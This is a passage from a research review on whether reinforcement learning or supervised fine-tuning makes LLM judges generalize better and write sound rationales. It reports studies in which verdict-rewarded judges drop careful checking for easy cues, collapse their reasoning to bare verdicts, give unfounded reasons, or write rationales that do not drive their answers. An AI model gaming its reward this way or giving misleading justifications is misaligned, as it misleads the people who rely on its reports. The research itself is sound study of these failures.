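RL's lead grows on less familiar data in the first three rows and shrinks or stays level in the other four. The two rows with the strongest growth compare a judge that reasons first with one that doesn't. Where both judges reason, the lead grows only for the writing-style judge, whose new-genre set covers just three authors. The matched experiments therefore offer little evidence that RL makes judges transfer better when both can reason.

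A judge's performance on one unfamiliar test set is also weak evidence of how it will perform on another. In *Reliability without Validity*, 11 of the 21 judges moved by four or more places in the ranking between three benchmarks. Part of the difficulty is specific to judging, because a mathematics problem has the same answer in every test set, but the standard for a better response can change. A judge trained on GPT-4's scores and tested on human votes is measured against a different standard from the one it was trained on, and no training method can teach it a standard that is missing from the labels.

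### Does SFT memorize and RL generalize?

The phrase comes from a 2025 study by Chu and colleagues, who compared the two methods on synthetic tasks. Research on more realistic problems soon reported similar results. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) summarizes one study in which RL on mathematics also improved models in other domains, while SFT often made them worse at tasks that don't need reasoning. RL also changed the models less, which may be why they lost less of their existing ability.

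Later papers attribute much of the gap to weak SFT baselines. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues gave the SFT model no long reasoning to imitate, and that the mathematics study trained for relatively few epochs. The SFT judge in the JudgeLRM comparison also had no long reasoning to imitate, since it was trained to give its score before its explanation.

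Using a card game from Chu and colleagues' study, Jin and colleagues found that when SFT continued for too long, RL could recover only part of the accuracy that SFT had destroyed. They traced the damage to the model's weight matrices, where SFT had rotated the main directions along which each matrix acts but had hardly changed how strongly it acts along them. Undoing the rotation for the top 20% of directions, or in the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70 to 80% of the accuracy under changed rules. Nobody has yet run this analysis on a judge.

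The most direct challenge to the slogan is from November 2026. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes*, trained Qwen models on mathematics problems and tested them on twelve other reasoning tasks. RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did worse than RL, as in the earlier studies. But RL had generated eight solutions per problem, so the group gave SFT more text to learn from:

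- With about 39,000 correct solutions, the same number that RL had found, SFT came close to RL on the other tasks.
- With about 138,000 solutions, matching everything RL had sampled and including the wrong ones, SFT did about as well as RL.
- With the same number of solutions, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B, SFT did better than RL.

The best SFT model therefore depended on a finished RL run for most of its training text. This agrees with Sheng and colleagues' finding that SFT on an RL run's saved outputs can nearly reproduce the RL model. It weakens the claim that the SFT loss causes memorization, but it doesn't make RL unnecessary.

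Formatting may also explain some of the original gap. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, the RL model scored 45.7, and the SFT model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1. Random guessing would score about 10, so most of the SFT model's outputs probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read. Unreadable verdicts could similarly make a judge appear to generalize poorly.

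The judge experiments have the same imbalance in training text that Hou and colleagues corrected. In both Hong and colleagues' study and Think-J, GRPO used more rationales per pair than the training it was compared with. For a comparable test with judges, researchers would save all the rationales from the RL run, including those with wrong verdicts, and fine-tune the original model on the same number.

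## Whether reinforcement learning improves the critique or only the verdict

The experiments so far score judges on their verdicts. But people also read a judge's rationale to decide whether to trust the verdict, and models can use it to revise an answer. RL on verdict correctness doesn't directly reward a sound rationale. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, state the problem formally. With *z* for the rationale, a judge's average reward on a pair is

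> Σ π(*z* | *q*) π(*l* | *q*, *z*) = π(*l* | *q*), summed over all rationales *z*

If the reward depends only on the verdict, two judges that are right equally often earn the same average reward, even if one checks the facts and the other just praises the longer answer.

The reward can still favour sound rationales indirectly, because they lead to the right verdict more often. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind the writing-style judge) points out that this works less well for judging than for mathematics, since a judge has only two possible verdicts. Suppose half of a judge's rationales are sound, and that sound ones lead to the right verdict 95% of the time and unsound ones 60%. Then only 61% of the rewarded rationales are sound. If unsound reasoning reached the right answer just 5% of the time, as it might on a hard mathematics problem, 95% of the rewarded rationales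 would be sound.

Rationale SFT does train the critique directly, but nothing in its loss checks whether the judge's own critique of a new pair is true.

### Examples chosen by the researchers

Developers of RL judges often use examples to support claims of better reasoning. Whitehouse and colleagues describe J1 setting out criteria, writing its own reference answer and re-checking its first assessment. Chen, Hu and colleagues show JudgeLRM catching a wrong founding date missed by their SFT judge, which gives its scores before its explanation.

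RM-R1's sickle-cell example shows how such evidence can mislead. The critique seems careful, but its point about vision loss is wrong, and a reader without medical knowledge might not notice.

Selected examples show that a judge can write a certain kind of rationale, but not how often it does. A judge that wrote sound rationales for only 10% of pairs would still produce about 100 good examples per 1,000 pairs. The examples also need a baseline, because an instruction-tuned model can list criteria or draft a reference answer before any RL. A better test would count these behaviours in the untrained, SFT and RL judges' outputs on the same pairs, and check whether the criteria and reference answers were good.

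### Scoring rationales before and after RL

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared judges' reasons with those of human annotators. They used HelpSteer3, whose annotators explained their preferences, and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. Another model then matched the judge's reasons to these points one to one. Their score, rationale consistency, is the average share of human points that the judge also makes, with credit for partial matches.

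In one of their examples, a user wants short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100. The annotators made four points, including that response A leaves out the game's name and exceeds 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both correctly preferred response B. o3 made three of the four points, for a score of 0.75. o3-mini made none of them, and praised B's emoji and its claim to be under 100 characters.

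The group then trained a judge with GRPO, rewarding only the verdict. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.251 to 0.211 on HelpSteer3, and from 0.239 to 0.168 on a separate set of 207 creative-writing pairs. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. Wang and colleagues argue that careful checking has little effect on the reward, so the judge drops it for easier cues.

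Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with PPO in *R-Align*. Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled a reference rationale for each pair, then checked whether the judge's rationale identified the same decisive reasons. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts whose rationale failed this check, so lower is better. The last row for each model size shows a judge that was rewarded only when its verdict was correct and its rationale passed the check.

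| Qwen3 judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 45.8 | 24.6 | 45.2 |
| 8B, RL on the verdict | 44.6 | 25.9 | 47.4 |
| 8B, RL on verdict and rationale | 34.6 | 21.7 | 34.9 |
| 14B, untrained | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| 14B, RL on the verdict | 46.9 | 29.0 | 45.7 |
| 14B, RL on verdict and rationale | 29.2 | 14.6 | 26.9 |

RL on the verdict made the 14B judge's rationales worse on all three test sets and left the 8B judge's about the same. On HelpSteer3, the 14B judge's accuracy rose slightly, from 741 to 755 correct verdicts per 1,000 pairs, but the number of correct verdicts with a sound rationale fell from 445 to 401.

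One weakness of this measure is that a judge can have a valid reason that Gemini didn't list. Gemini's own rationales fail the check for only 2 to 6% of its correct verdicts, far less often than those of most other strong models, which suggests it partly measures similarity to Gemini. Wang and colleagues' human reference points avoid this problem, and two different matching models gave almost identical scores. Both groups compare RL judges with untrained ones, so their results show how a verdict reward affects rationales but not whether rationale SFT would have done better.

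Lai and colleagues also tested two finished 32B judges from the RM-R1 project. The one that learned from Claude's and o3's rationales before RL failed the check on 32.9% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. The one built on DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model failed on 50.7%, though the two judges' accuracy differed by only two points. The teachers' rationales may have helped, but the judges also started from different models.

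### A judge that stopped reasoning

In a more extreme case, the rationale disappeared during RL. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to read a research goal and two ideas and predict which idea would score higher on a benchmark. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and reserved 869 for testing. They report position-consistent accuracy, where independent random guessing would score 25%.

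The RL training used two variants of GRPO. DAPO averages the loss over all tokens in a batch and changes the clipping to encourage exploration. Dr. GRPO removes GRPO's divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of rewards. The table includes two other test sets, one from fields outside language processing and one built by another group.

| Training | Main test | Other fields | Other group's test |
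|---|---|---|---|
| None, with reasoning | 25.3 | 12.6 | 20.1 |
| Answer-only SFT | 77.1 | 45.7 | 63.4 |
| Rationale SFT | 37.5 | 29.3 | not reported |
| RL only (DAPO) | 72.7 | 46.0 | 65.9 |
| Rationale SFT, then DAPO | 71.4 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| Rationale SFT, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4 | 49.1 | 67.5 |

Rationale SFT scored only 37.51%, and RL closed about 85% of the gap between that score and the answer-only baseline. But rationale SFT used only 170 training examples, taken from papers that explained why one method had beaten another. RL used most of the other 10,000 or so training pairs, so the improvement can't be credited to the training method alone. SFT on a larger set of 2,738 rationale examples written by GPT-5 scored 25.5%, no better than the untrained model.

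Answer-only SFT beats the best RL model by 4.4 points on the main test, just above the threshold of about 4.1. On each of the other two tests, at least one RL model beats answer-only SFT, but only one of those leads is above the threshold. Mule and colleagues report that their trained models gave the same verdict on more than 85% of pairs when the order of the ideas was swapped.

During RL without a supervised stage, the outputs first grew very long and the reward fell. The outputs then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the required format and a verdict, and the reward recovered. When the researchers penalized outputs shorter than 600 characters, the model repeated three or four sentences before its verdict. If the reported 72.7% was measured after the outputs shrank, it is in effect the score of a model that answers immediately. Comparing it with the 77.1% for answer-only SFT would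 then compare two models that do no real reasoning, and the SFT model would score higher.

Starting with rationale SFT prevented the collapse under DAPO, and the model kept writing coherent rationales. Under Dr. GRPO, the rationales became shorter and often superficial. Some gave "more recent" as the reason for preferring an idea, although the descriptions contained no dates. Both models scored 71.35% on the main test, so accuracy did not reflect the difference. These observations come from reading outputs, and rationale quality was not scored. Even a coherent rationale may have had little influence on the verdict.

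### Whether the rationale affects the answer

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested that influence directly in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. Their 40 tasks are puzzles, such as transforming a matrix or solving a small sudoku, and none involves judging answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by RL on the final answer and tracked two properties of its reasoning.

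The first is causal importance of reasoning (CIR). They cut the reasoning off after each token *k*, made the model answer at once, and recorded *p*ₖ, the probability of the answer it gives after its full reasoning of *T* tokens. Then

> CIR = (1/*T*) Σₖ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*ₜ), where *p*ₜ is the probability after all *T* tokens

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a judge has nearly decided on verdict B before it writes anything, giving it a probability of 0.90, and raises that to 0.95 after its full rationale. The divergence is 0.005, using natural logarithms. If the judge had started at 0.20, the divergence would be 0.33.

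The second measure is sufficiency of reasoning (SR). The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and ask GPT-4o mini to work out the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of cases in which the two answers match. A low SR means the reasoning is too vague to follow without the question.

After RL alone, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On tasks that ended with both measures below 0.15, a model trained by RL to answer without reasoning did about as well as the one that reasoned. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points, a far larger gain than RL usually brings on judging benchmarks.

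Yu and colleagues then took eight tasks on which CIR and SR had both been close to zero, and fine-tuned the model on reasoning from o3-mini before RL. With RL alone, CIR ended at about 0.05 and SR below 0.1. Fine-tuning on 64 examples first raised them to about 0.4 and 0.65, and with 512 examples SR reached about 0.75. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50 and 63% with the larger sets. The SFT targets included the reasoning but not the final answer, so the model wasn't simply memorizing solutions.

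Researchers could measure CIR on judges without much change, but SR would need a stricter definition, because a rationale that calls answer B better in every way would score well by giving away the verdict without offering any evidence. Some evidence also favours RL, since GRPO made explaining first more accurate for the YuFeng-XGuard safety classifier, where SFT alone had not. This suggests the explanations became more useful to the classifier, but it doesn't show that they were correct.

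### Rewarding the rationale as well

RL doesn't have to reduce rationale quality, because the reward can include the rationale. Wang and colleagues multiplied the verdict reward by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched the human ones. Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 rose to 0.372, compared with 0.211 for the verdict-only judge. On creative writing it reached 0.253, barely above the untrained model's 0.239. Accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 70.0% to 79.1% for the 14B judge and from 75.7% to 82.0% for the 30B one, and both gains exceed the threshold of about 6 points. The new reward also used human explanations that the verdict-only judges never saw, so the gains reflect extra information as well as a better objective.

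The verdict still has to count. When the group rewarded only the rationale, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

EnGRICH extends this approach to pairs without human explanations. One model writes up to five points that a good rationale should make about the pair. A second model marks each point as covered, missing or misstated. If *m* points are covered, *u* are missing and *e* are misstated, the rationale's score is

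> *q* = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

The judge earns 1 + 0.5*q* for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a malformed output. Here *q* is the critique's score. If the critique covers two of four points, omits one and misstates one, *q* is 4/7 and a right verdict earns 1.29. Covering all four would earn 1.5. Because the reward also depends on the critique, the judge can still learn from a pair on which all eight outputs reach the right verdict.

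Li and colleagues trained several judges from one pool of 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which have human critiques. The table shows average scores over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Pairs available | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| SFT on human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| GRPO, verdict and match with human reasons | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| DPO on the judge's own rationales | 60,000 | 65.8 | 66.9 |
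| GRPO, verdict only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The two judges trained on 12,000 pairs had the same labels and human critiques. One learned to imitate the critiques, while the other was trained with RL and rewarded for matching their reasons. The RL judge scored 4.5 and 1.4 points higher. The table provides another close comparison of offline and online training, between DPO and verdict-only GRPO. Both used the same pool and number of updates, and GRPO scored only 0.1 and 0.6 points higher.

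EnGRICH's rationales agreed better with human critiques than those of the SFT, DPO and verdict-only GRPO judges. Removing only *q* from the reward raised the share of correct verdicts with unreliable rationales from 28.1% to 34.2% for Qwen and from 17.1% to 25.8% for Gemma. Average accuracy fell by about two points for both models.

Offline training can use the same kind of signal. Sun and colleagues scored rationales on whether their claims were supported, whether they covered the important issues, and whether they justified the verdict. They then trained a judge with DPO, using some pairs in which both outputs had the right verdict but one had a better rationale. Their Qwen3-8B judge scored 2.7 points higher on RM-Bench and 3.7 points higher on JudgeBench than a judge trained on verdict correctness with data from the same source. The JudgeBench difference is within sampling error.

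Rationale quality may also affect models trained against a judge. Lai and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B model with either the untrained Qwen3-14B or RRM-32B as its judge. The judges' accuracy was within a point on all three test sets, but RRM-32B gave unsound rationales much more often. The model improved when trained with Qwen3-14B and got much worse with RRM-32B. These judges differ in many other ways, so Wang and colleagues' experiment is a cleaner test. They trained the same starting model against their two 30B judges, which differed only in their training reward. On creative writing, the model scored 69.1% when trained with the judge that had learned from human reasons and 62.0% with the verdict-only judge.
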